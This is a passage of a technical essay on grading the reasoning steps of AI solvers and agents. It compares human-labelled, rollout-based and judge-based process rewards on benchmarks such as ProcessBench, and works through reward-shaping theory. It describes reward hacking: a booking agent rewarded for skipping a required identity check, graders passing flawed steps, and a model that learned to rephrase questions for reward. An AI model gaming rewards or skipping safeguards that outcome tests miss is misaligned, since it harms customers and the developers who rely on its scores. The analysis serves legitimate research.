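A valid step should pass even if it doesn't lead to a solution. Under the PRM800K instructions, labellers could give the top mark to a sensible attempt that turned out to be in the wrong direction, as long as the dead end wasn't immediately obvious. This condition asks labellers to look ahead only as far as a reasonable solver could have seen at the time, so they still judge the step on the evidence then available. In practice, passing such steps can stall a solution. In the first phase of labelling, solutions grew one approved step at a time, and many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

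Guesses are sound if the solver presents them as guesses. One problem in the PRM800K paper is to find an odd number $t$ below 23 such that $t + 2$ is the inverse of $t$ modulo 23. The model reduces this to $(t+1)^2 \equiv 2$ and writes that it can try some values. It tries 3 for $t+1$, notes that $3^2 = 9$ doesn't work, and tries 5, which does. The reward model rightly accepted every step, because proposing to try 3 is not a claim that 3 works, which would have been false. Writing "the answer is 17" with no working would have been true but unjustified.

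Omissions are awkward to score because there is no step to mark down. The PRM800K instructions address this with the example of solving $x^2 + x = 0$. A solver who writes "if $x$ is not 0, then we can divide by $x$" has said nothing wrong. The error comes at "Answer: $x = -1$", where the solver presents the answer as complete without having considered $x = 0$. The same reasoning applies to the missing identity check. The agent may greet a customer without checking who they are, but it breaks a rule if it then opens the booking.

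Researchers disagree about how to grade a step that follows correctly from an earlier error. In the baker's problem, the solver wrote "4 × 12 = 42" and then "42 − 30 = 12 rolls are left". *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. By this rule, the second step is erroneous because 18 rolls are left, even though its conclusion follows from the first step.

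Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by having labellers stop at the first negative step. This kept the labelling work comparable to judging a whole solution, which also means looking for a first mistake when the answer isn't known. It also made the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner. Both methods give the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the location of the error when the solution is wrong. Many later datasets follow this convention but differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) labels all of them incorrect.

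Other researchers grade the later steps individually. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) identifies the premises each step uses. A miscalculation such as 4 × 12 = 42 is a "native error", and a valid step that relies on it is an "accumulation error". A later step that did not use the 42 would be neither. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) codes premises and conclusions separately, with a category for correct conclusions drawn from false premises. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, does not automatically mark every step after an early error as wrong.

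For agents, grading each step individually seems clearly better. If the booking agent skips the identity check and later lies about it, the lie is clearly a new violation, and a grader that stopped at the first error would miss it. Individual grading also gives credit for repairs. A solver who writes "wait, 4 × 12 is 48" has taken a sound step, but that step is still marked faulty if the label covers the whole solution so far. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics were not designed for reasoning that corrects itself.

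Sometimes the standard doesn't cover a step. A proof checker rejects such a step because it accepts only what its rules allow. A company can't list every harmless thing an employee may do, so its rules need a different default. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, models should default to inaction when two platform-level principles conflict. For steps the instructions didn't cover, PRM800K labellers could answer "unsure", and the researchers reviewed those steps and updated the instructions. A grader without such an option may guess whether the step will turn out well, which means scoring its expected success instead of its legitimacy.

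### Steps that only look right

Even with a good standard, a judge can reward steps that only look sound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained on such rewards may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Lightman and colleagues published several steps that their reward model wrongly accepted. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution gives five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour. This step reads well, but there are ten ways, because Bob now holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him.

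In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured how often graders make this kind of mistake on PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with labelled errors. They also retrained one of the graders, Qwen-PRM-7B, with their PRISM method.

| Grader | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
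| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B after PRISM | 87.3% | 52.9% |

Qwen-PRM-7B passed 69.3% of wrong steps, while GenPRM-7B had the opposite bias and rejected almost half of the correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute over-crediting partly to training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are correct, so a model that leans towards "correct" is usually right. But imbalance can't be the whole cause, because the model still passed 67% of wrong steps after they retrained it on matched pairs of right and wrong steps with the usual loss, which scores each step separately.

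Over-crediting limits what a system can gain by sampling more solutions. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong ones that the grader passes, and $\beta$ the share of correct ones that it fails. If the system picks at random among the solutions that pass, then with enough samples its chance of a correct pick approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

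If $\alpha$ is zero, the limit is 1, and rejecting good solutions only makes the system need more samples. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the system cannot exceed the limit however many samples it draws. Suppose 30% of solutions are correct and the grader errs on whole solutions as often as Qwen-PRM-7B does on steps. The limit is then about 37%. With the error rates after PRISM, it is about 44%, and it would be about 46% if the retrained grader still passed as much correct work as before.

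PRISM trains the grader on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. The loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r^{\text{right}} - r^{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Human labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took steps from later in a solution and used them as wrong continuations of an earlier point, which brought the total to about 220,000. Training starts with pairs that the grader already separates well and moves on to closer ones.

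Some of these choices suit search better than judging legitimacy. A step taken from later in the solution may be true but premature, like writing the root of a quadratic before simplifying it, so PRISM partly teaches the grader to penalise missing work. The training also discards pairs in which the grader scores the wrong step above the right one, because they are too hard to learn from reliably. These pairs are the clearest cases of over-crediting. On ProcessBench, the retrained grader's overall scores stayed about level or fell slightly.

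Agrawal and colleagues call the absolute level of the scores a nuisance quantity, since only the difference between scores affects which step a system chooses. That is reasonable for choosing the next line of a proof, but a grader that has to stop an agent from doing something forbidden needs the absolute level, because one action will rank first even when every available action is forbidden.

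## Where the two scores disagree

A step can be sound or unsound, and it can leave the agent likely or unlikely to succeed. That makes four combinations:

| | Success is likely | Success is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step | On the baker's problem, a solver writes 4 × 12 = 48. | On an Olympiad problem, a solver makes a correct first deduction and goes on to finish one time in twenty. |
| Unsound step | The booking agent changes a flight without checking who is asking. | The booking agent, again without checking, moves the flight to the wrong date and ends the conversation. |

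Both scores are high for "4 × 12 = 48" and low for the wrong date. They disagree on the Olympiad deduction, which is sound but has an expected-success score of only 0.05, and on the unchecked change, which breaks the airline's rule but will probably give the customer what they asked for.

Xie and colleagues call an unsound step with a high rollout label a false positive, and a sound step with a low one a false negative. These terms fit only if the label is meant to measure soundness, and both labels may still be accurate as forecasts of success.

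How often the scores disagree also depends on what counts as likely. A fixed threshold such as one half rejects most sound steps on hard problems. Using the advantage, which is the change in the chance of success after a step, avoids this. If the policy solves the Olympiad problem 2% of the time from the bare question and 5% of the time after the deduction, the deduction has an advantage of +0.03 and counts as a good step. The advantage doesn't resolve the disagreement in the booking case.

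### The booking case in numbers

Suppose the customer has asked for the new date, and the agent can either ask for proof of identity or open the booking at once. (All the figures here are invented.) If it skips the check, it completes the task 90% of the time. The failures come from opening the wrong booking, because the agent has only a name to go on. If it asks, the check brings up the right booking, but the conversation gets longer and the agent often blunders later, for instance by forgetting which date the customer wanted. It then succeeds only 60% of the time. If the policy picks each option half the time,

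$$V = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75,$$

so skipping the check has an advantage of +0.15 and asking has one of −0.15. A legitimacy score based on the airline's rule is 0 for skipping and 1 for asking.

Now suppose the developers improve only the later steps. The agent keeps a note of the date, so asking now leads to success 96% of the time. Skipping still succeeds 90% of the time, since the note doesn't help the agent find the right booking.

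| | Success after asking | Success after skipping | $V$ | Advantage of asking | Advantage of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| After the improvement | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

Both signs have changed, although the question, the rule and what the agent knew at that moment are the same as before. The legitimacy scores are still 1 and 0.

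The signs changed because the check happens to help the agent find the booking. If the check only kept impostors out, better later steps could at most make asking as likely to succeed as skipping, because the database would end up the same either way and the extra question could still go wrong.

The size of an advantage depends on the policy's habits. If the policy skips the check with probability $p$, then

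$$A(\text{skip}) = (1-p)\,(Q_{\text{skip}} - Q_{\text{ask}}), \qquad A(\text{ask}) = -p\,(Q_{\text{skip}} - Q_{\text{ask}}).$$

With the original success rates and an agent that skips nine times in ten, skipping has an advantage of +0.03 and asking has one of −0.27, so the habitual violation looks almost neutral and the rare proper step looks like a serious mistake. A search of the logs for steps with unusually large advantages would find few of the violations.

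A developer could instead change the outcome measure to count the harm. Say 2% of callers are impostors, and a change made for an impostor earns $-c$ instead of 1. The expected return from skipping is then $0.9 \times (0.98 - 0.02c)$, or $0.882 - 0.018c$. If asking still returns 0.6, skipping is worse only when $c$ is above about 15.7. A grader can apply the rule without knowing how common impostors are or how bad it is to serve one, but the developer needs both numbers, and a modest error in either can change which action scores higher.

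### What pulls the scores apart

A rough formula shows where the disagreements come from. For an unsound step, let $r$ be the chance that the policy later repairs the error, $c$ the chance that an unrepaired error still passes the outcome test, and $g_u$ the chance that the rest of the work goes well. For a sound step, let $g_s$ be the chance that the rest goes well. Then

$$Q_{\text{unsound}} \approx g_u\,[\,r + (1-r)\,c\,], \qquad Q_{\text{sound}} \approx g_s.$$

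Later repair raises $r$, as when the completer went back and corrected "4 × 12 = 42" in the baker's problem.

An expected-success score can recover after an error even if the error is never corrected. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model to estimate, after every token, the rating that the finished response would get. One response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8. The estimate dropped sharply at the 10 and then partly recovered as correct numbers followed, although the list was still wrong. Nikulkov notes that such an estimate reflects the expected final outcome, not the intrinsic quality of the text so far.

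Luck raises $c$, for example when a second mistake cancels the first. After "4 × 12 = 42", a solver might write "42 − 30 = 18", which is also false but leads to the correct answer of 6 bags. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for errors in 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. Cancelling errors, lucky guesses and memorised answers can all produce such solutions.

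If the solver has memorised that the answer is 6, the steps before it hardly affect the chance of success, so $c$ is close to 1 for almost any mistake in them. Solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning can end up in training data. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran a model that checks reasoning on a widely used set of synthetic solutions whose creators had verified only the final answers. They estimate that 7% of these solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, which was close to what experts found.

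Later blunders lower $g_s$, and sound steps take the blame. This is why asking for identification scored 0.60 at first.

Finally, the outcome test may not detect the harm. Skipping the identity check leaves no trace in the airline's database, so $c$ is exactly 1 and the violation does not lower the agent's score.

As a policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes and recovers from more of them. The chance of success then approaches 1 after both sound and unsound steps, except after irreversible errors. Stronger agents should therefore have fewer sound steps with low expected-success scores and more unsound steps with high ones. Greater ability doesn't reduce harm that the outcome test can't detect.

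### The Qwen team's comparison of labels

To find out how often a grader recognises unsound steps, researchers need a test with reliable labels. The standard one comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The grader has to name the first step that contains an error or declare the whole solution correct. Its score on each collection is

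$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step and $b$ is the share of correct solutions that it clears. A grader that approves everything has $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, so it scores zero.

Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics had to agree on each label. Zheng and colleagues used up to five experts per solution and dropped about 30% of the solutions during annotation, mostly because the experts did not agree. The benchmark therefore leaves out the errors that specialists dispute. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts all agreed on only 48%.

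Zhang and colleagues, from the same team at Alibaba, used ProcessBench for the most thorough comparison of training labels so far. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on several sets of step labels. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions in two ways, by counting successful rollouts and by asking a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each step. They also used 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K and 440,000 rollout-labelled samples from Math-Shepherd.

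| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best of eight, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, on the same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best results with less than a third as much data. But the human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, also contains different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Rollouts and the judge are easier to compare because both were used to label the same solutions, and the judge's labels led to a score 6.4 points higher.

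The averages don't show the large difference between easy and hard problems. On GSM8K, the grader trained on the team's rollout labels had the highest F1, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. On Omni-MATH it had the lowest, at 19.8, compared with 44.3 and 36.1. This was partly because it rejected correct solutions. It accepted 91% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 54% of the correct Omni-MATH ones, as one would expect if sound steps on hard problems leave success unlikely. The grader trained on human labels accepted 86% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, even though its training problems all came from MATH.

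The grader trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels had the opposite fault of being too lenient. It cleared 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. A user therefore can't predict whether a grader will be too harsh or too lenient just from knowing that its labels came from rollouts.

The last column of the table comes from best-of-N selection, the usual test of graders before ProcessBench. A solver writes $N$ solutions to each problem, the grader scores them, and researchers count how often the top-scoring solution has the right final answer. In this test, a 7-billion-parameter solver wrote eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks. The three sets of labels that had done best on ProcessBench finished in reverse order, with the team's rollout labels first and the human labels last.

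The reversal is weak evidence. Only one point separates the three averages, a simple majority vote beat all of them with 66.2%, and Math-Shepherd's rollout labels came last on both tests. A 16-point gap on ProcessBench nearly disappeared when the graders had to choose between solutions, which is more striking than the reversal.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Much of the explanation lies in solutions that go wrong on the way and still end on the right answer. In ProcessBench, their share among solutions with right answers rises with difficulty:

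| Collection | Right answers examined | Share with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

Zhang and colleagues annotated a random sample of correct answers from their own solver and saw the same rise. The ProcessBench figures come from open models of 2024 and earlier, so they do not describe current models. Yeadon and colleagues found a rate of 16% for frontier models in physics, which is lower than the Omni-MATH figure, but they studied a different subject and used a different standard of error.

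ProcessBench contains 521 of these flawed solutions with right answers, and most graders miss the errors in most of them. The public Math-Shepherd model found the error in 13.9%, averaged over the four collections, and a grader trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Only the two graders that Zhang and colleagues released themselves found it in more than half, with 53.9% for the smaller and 58.1% for the larger.

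Some of this is general weakness at finding errors. To isolate the effect of a right answer, one can take two graders built on the same 7-billion-parameter model and compare how often each finds the error, first across all flawed solutions and then only in those with right answers.

| Training labels | MATH: all flawed solutions | MATH: flawed, right answer | Omni-MATH: all flawed solutions | Omni-MATH: flawed, right answer |
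|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 48.0% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 18.9% | 9.6% | 4.0% | 1.2% |

The grader trained on human labels found errors about equally well whether the solution's final answer was right or wrong. The grader trained on rollouts was at most half as good at finding errors when the answer was right as when it was wrong. The rollout labels had taught it to treat those errors as harmless because they didn't prevent the solution from reaching the right answer.

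### Why the choice of test picks the winner

Suppose a solver writes eight solutions to a hard problem. Seven end on wrong answers, and one contains a false step but ends on the right answer. Best-of-N selection rewards choosing that one. A perfect forecaster of success always picks it, but a perfect judge of soundness finds a fault in all eight and has no particular basis for preferring it. On ProcessBench, the same solution lowers the forecaster's score, because the forecaster does not flag the false step, and raises the soundness judge's score. By the Omni-MATH figures, a solution with a right answer is more likely than not to contain a false step.

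The largest gap in the study is between two 72-billion-parameter models, an outcome reward model trained to score complete solutions and the process reward model that Zhang and colleagues released. The gap does not show when the models are used to select solutions. When they chose the best of eight, the outcome model reached 68.9% and the process model 69.3%. With 64 solutions on a slightly different set of benchmarks, the outcome model was ahead, with 60.5% to 59.2%. On ProcessBench, however, the process model scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9.

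That would be a fair verdict for someone who wants right answers and will discard the working. For step-by-step search, the researchers expect value models to work better, because the step that looks most correct may not lead to a solution. But if people will read the working, or if the steps have effects of their own, best-of-N selection is a nearly useless test of the grader, since a grader can score well without detecting the flaws that matter.

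Zhang and colleagues also argue that best-of-N selection changes the graders that developers tune for it. A system that ranks solutions by their lowest step score, or by the product of their step scores, depends heavily on where the lowest score falls. For four public graders, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The researchers interpret this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome.

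Tuning may well have contributed, but an expected-success score would behave this way even without it. Once the answer is written, the chance of success is either 0 or 1. A perfect forecast therefore drops to 0, its lowest value, on the final line of every solution with a wrong answer, unless it was already at 0.

Forecasts also have to be combined differently from scores of each step's own correctness. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If each score forecasts the same final result, multiplying them counts that result several times. Suppose the forecasts are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 for one solution and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 for another. The products are 0.21 and 0.30, so a system that multiplies the forecasts picks the second solution, although the first is much more likely to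 be right.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score when a grader was trained on rollouts, and report that this worked better for the graders they trained. Their results for public graders are less clear. With Math-Shepherd's model, the last score gave 64.1% and the product 64.2%. The best-of-eight averages above all use the product, so they may understate how well the team's own rollout labels can perform.

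Judges that read the reasoning can also end up grading the answer if they are told what it is. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in their physics solutions, with and without an answer labelled as correct in the prompt. Giving the models the answer raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, which the models flagged 30 percentage points more often. They did no better, and possibly worse, on flawed solutions with right answers, where the rate fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). There were only 24 such solutions, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of them.

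The researchers then gave seven of the models wrong answers and said they were correct. When the wrong answer matched the solution's, flagging fell by 66 points, to well below its level when the models had no answer. When the solution was sound and the answer they gave contradicted it, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. The models were supposed to check the argument line by line, but their verdicts depended largely on whether the last line matched the answer they had been given.

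### Keeping the labels on which both methods agree

Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering to address the weakness of rollout labels. They labeled each solution twice, once with rollouts and once with a judge, and kept it only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found none. About 40% of their 860,000 solutions passed. On ProcessBench, a grader trained on the solutions that passed did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. In best-of-eight selection, the differences were marginal.

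Hard and soft rollout labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. In a filtered solution, the hard label and the judge's verdict agree on where the first error is, so the hard label now shows whether a step is sound. A soft label still gives a correct step only 0.4 if the completer fails from there six times in ten.

For their released graders, the researchers started from 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-eight selection, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 and 69.3%. Both beat the majority vote of 66.2%, and no other process reward model in the comparison did, so better error detection doesn't have to reduce selection accuracy.

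The filter discards solutions on which the two methods disagree, such as those where the judge marks a step as wrong but the hard label marks it as correct because the completer still reached the right answer from there. The training data should therefore contain few flawed solutions with right answers, yet the released graders are the best of the open ones at spotting them. Presumably they learned to recognise errors from the clear cases and could then spot them elsewhere. The filter doesn't show which method was right about a discarded solution, and because both methods used Qwen models, some mistakes they share will have passed through it.

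Xie and colleagues correct disputed labels instead of dropping the solutions. Their method discounts rollouts that succeed by retracting the step, then lets the grader revise its own labels. It raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 57.4 with the same 128,000 solutions, and raised accuracy in best-of-eight selection from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote. Noisy rollout labels hurt a grader on both tests, and the conflict between the tests appears only when the labels are accurate enough for the difference between soundness and success to matter.

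### ProcessBench scores in 2026

Trained graders have improved little on ProcessBench since the beginning of 2025. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter grader, between the 73.5 of the smaller Qwen grader and the 78.3 of the much larger one. o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scores 87.9 without special training as a grader.

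| Grader | Source of training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, with a prompt | No step labels for this task | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a judge, where they agree | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | A teacher model's analyses and human-labelled examples | 75.8 |
| SPRM, 4 billion parameters | Final answers only | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human annotators | 56.5 |
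| TCRM, 8 billion parameters | Final answers only | 44.9 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | Rollouts | 31.5 |

TCRM is a version of Nikulkov's reward model trained on mathematics. It is designed as a value function, so its score of 44.9 gives some idea of how well a grader can do on a test of soundness by forecasting success.

SPRM's 60.0 is harder to reconcile with this pattern. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) used Math-Shepherd's solutions and their final results, but not the step labels. It trained a model to predict the result from the whole solution, then divided this prediction among the steps according to how much each one moved it. Dividing up a single prediction gave an F1 of 50.2, compared with 35.5 for labels made from the differences between successive predictions. The rest of the gain came from discarding labels that a second calculation contradicted and from comparing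 each step with similar steps in other solutions.

So a grader can learn a good deal about errors from outcomes alone, at least in mathematics, where a false step usually lowers the chance of a right answer. The comparison with human labels favors SPRM somewhat, because SPRM builds on a newer model. SPRM also accepted only 60% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, while the PRM800K grader accepted 87% in Bao and colleagues' tests. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds step annotations particularly important for ProcessBench, and reports a very low F1 for a grader trained on pseudo-labels.

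GPRM raises a different difficulty, because it grades each step using the steps that come after it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that an exploratory step can look like a mistake until later reasoning takes it up. Their grader placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Using later steps is harmless if they only clarify what a step meant, for instance that "let $t = 3$" was a trial and not a claim. But GPRM also checks whether later steps make reasonable use of the current one, so a step can score well because of what followed it. The score is then no longer purely a measure of legitimacy, even though GPRM does well on a benchmark of correctness.

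A high ProcessBench score is also weaker evidence than it seems that a grader can tell soundness from success. A grader that found the exact error in every solution with a wrong answer and approved every solution with a right one would miss all 521 flawed solutions with right answers. Based on the benchmark's counts, its F1 would still be 98.3 on GSM8K, 91.4 on MATH, 86.1 on OlympiadBench and 79.4 on Omni-MATH. The average, 88.8, is higher than any score in the table. Testing whether a grader can make the distinction requires looking at the flawed solutions with right answers separately.

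Strong reasoning models can also now easily tell whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error. Wu, Kong and colleagues found in late 2025 that these models did this with an F1 above 90, though they scored nearer 80 at naming the exact step. The solutions came from models that didn't reason at length, and the researchers think such models make more elementary mistakes. On the researchers' own benchmark, which includes subtler errors, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, scored 64.1 at naming the exact step, compared with 80.3 on ProcessBench.

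Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the steps. On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. Harder mathematics may not account for the whole drop, because the standard is also stricter and counts a true claim without sufficient support as an error. The weaker graders failed mainly by marking nearly every step correct.

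## What each score teaches when it is used as a reward

When a score is used as a reward, training changes the agent to collect more of that score. A developer therefore needs to know which policy collects the most over a whole trajectory. For advantages, the developer can work this out with a short calculation.

### Advantages add up to the outcome

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected outcome reward of the policy $\pi$ in training, which is its success rate when the reward is 1 or 0. Choose any policy $\mu$ as a reference, and reward each of $\pi$'s steps with its advantage under $\mu$, meaning how much the step changes $\mu$'s chance of finishing the task. When a model writes text, each step leads to exactly one next state, so

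$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = V^{\mu}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_h).$$

After the last step nothing is left to forecast, so $V^{\mu}(s_{H+1})$ is simply the outcome reward $R$. In the sum over a trajectory, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = R - V^{\mu}(s_1).$$

Taking the average over $\pi$'s trajectories gives

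$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

If some events are random, such as a customer's reply, the sum for a single trajectory also includes luck. The luck averages to zero, so the last equation still holds. Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, maximising the advantages is the same as maximising the outcome.

In the baker's problem, the four steps had advantages of 0, −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. They add up to −0.875, which is the final reward of 0 minus the completer's initial success rate of 0.875. For any solution that reaches the right answer, the advantages add up to 0.125, whether all its lines are true or two false ones cancel out.

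A scrupulous reference policy $\mu$ doesn't stop the advantage from favoring an improper step that succeeds more often. Suppose $\mu$ always asks the airline's customer for proof of identity and succeeds 60% of the time, while skipping the check would succeed 90% of the time. Skipping then has an advantage of +0.3, and asking has an advantage of 0. If $\mu$ always skips the check instead, the advantages are 0 and −0.3, so skipping still scores 0.3 higher than asking.

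Jia and colleagues use this identity, known as the performance difference lemma, to prove that a reward model trained on any policy's advantages leads to the right optimum. (Li and Li had shown this for the advantages of the optimal policy.) Their theorem also covers imperfect reward models. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on its test data, and let $C$ be the most by which any policy could over-represent a state and action compared with that data. If training gets within $\delta$ of the highest possible learned reward, the resulting policy's true return is within

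$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \delta$$

of the best possible. The bound grows with the number of steps $H$ and is weak if the trained policy can reach situations that are rare in the data.

Developers who use only an outcome reward often train on expected-success scores without knowing it. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that GRPO's update is the same as one that rewards each stretch of text shared by several attempts with the average outcome of those attempts. The proof assumes a common per-token form of the loss and one update per batch. Suppose five attempts at the booking task start by skipping the check and four of them succeed, while another five start by asking and three succeed. If the openings in each group match word for word, the update is the same as if a reward model had scored skipping 0.8 and asking 0.6.

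### Hints that leave the optimum alone

The identity is closely related to an older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. Careless shaping can teach unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016) describes, in lecture slides, an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

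Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the remedy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and reward each step with the change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 if later rewards count in full. A cyclist who completes a circle is back at the same potential and has gained nothing. The paper proves that adding $F$ never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other kind of added reward may change them unless one assumes more about the task. If the potential is $V^{\mu}$, the outcome reward plus $F$ is, on average, exactly the advantage under $\mu$.

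*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds however wrong the potential is, provided that the potential is zero at the end of every trajectory. But a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration to the wrong places, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of action values include the potential. Using a good forecast of success as the potential therefore gives the learner a head start.

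*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learner that gathers its own data can need exponentially more of it with outcome feedback than with feedback on every step. Adding a potential-based score for each step can therefore speed up learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour the reward favours. If the outcome reward favours skipping the identity check, it still does after a developer adds any such score.

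This is true even of a penalty for skipping the check, if the developer writes it as a potential. Let $\Phi$ be −0.5 once the agent has skipped the check and 0 otherwise. The agent loses 0.5 when it skips the check, but gets the 0.5 back at the last step because the potential must return to zero at the end.

### Why action values mislead

Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding steps with $Q^{\mu}$ instead of $A^{\mu}$ can make an agent lose at least a third of the achievable return. In their example, an agent goes left or right and then chooses between two final actions. These give a return of 1 or 0 on the left, and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The reference policy goes left and would choose the worse final action on either side. The table shows what an agent collects on each side if it chooses the better final action.

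| Route | Action values | Their sum | Advantages | Their sum | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 1/2, then 2/3 | 7/6 | 1/2, then 1/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of action values goes right and ends up with 2/3 instead of 1. When each step has only one possible result, that sum is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = R + \sum_{h=2}^{H} V^{\mu}(s_h),$$

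so the agent gets the outcome reward plus a payment for every promising position on the way. Lingering in such positions pays too. If the reference policy solves a problem nine times in ten, each restatement of the question earns about 0.9, and ten of them earn far more than the single point for a correct answer. This would explain why a model that Setlur and colleagues trained on a strong prover's action values learned only to rephrase the question.

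The guarantee for advantages holds only if the agent maximizes their sum. If it chooses each step by that step's score alone, it goes right under either score, because right scores 1/2 and left scores 0. The two scores always rank the options at a single decision the same way, since they differ only by $V^{\mu}(s)$, which is the same for every option. Choosing this way still improves on the reference policy, which earned 0. If the developer then recomputes the scores with the improved policy as the reference, the agent goes left.

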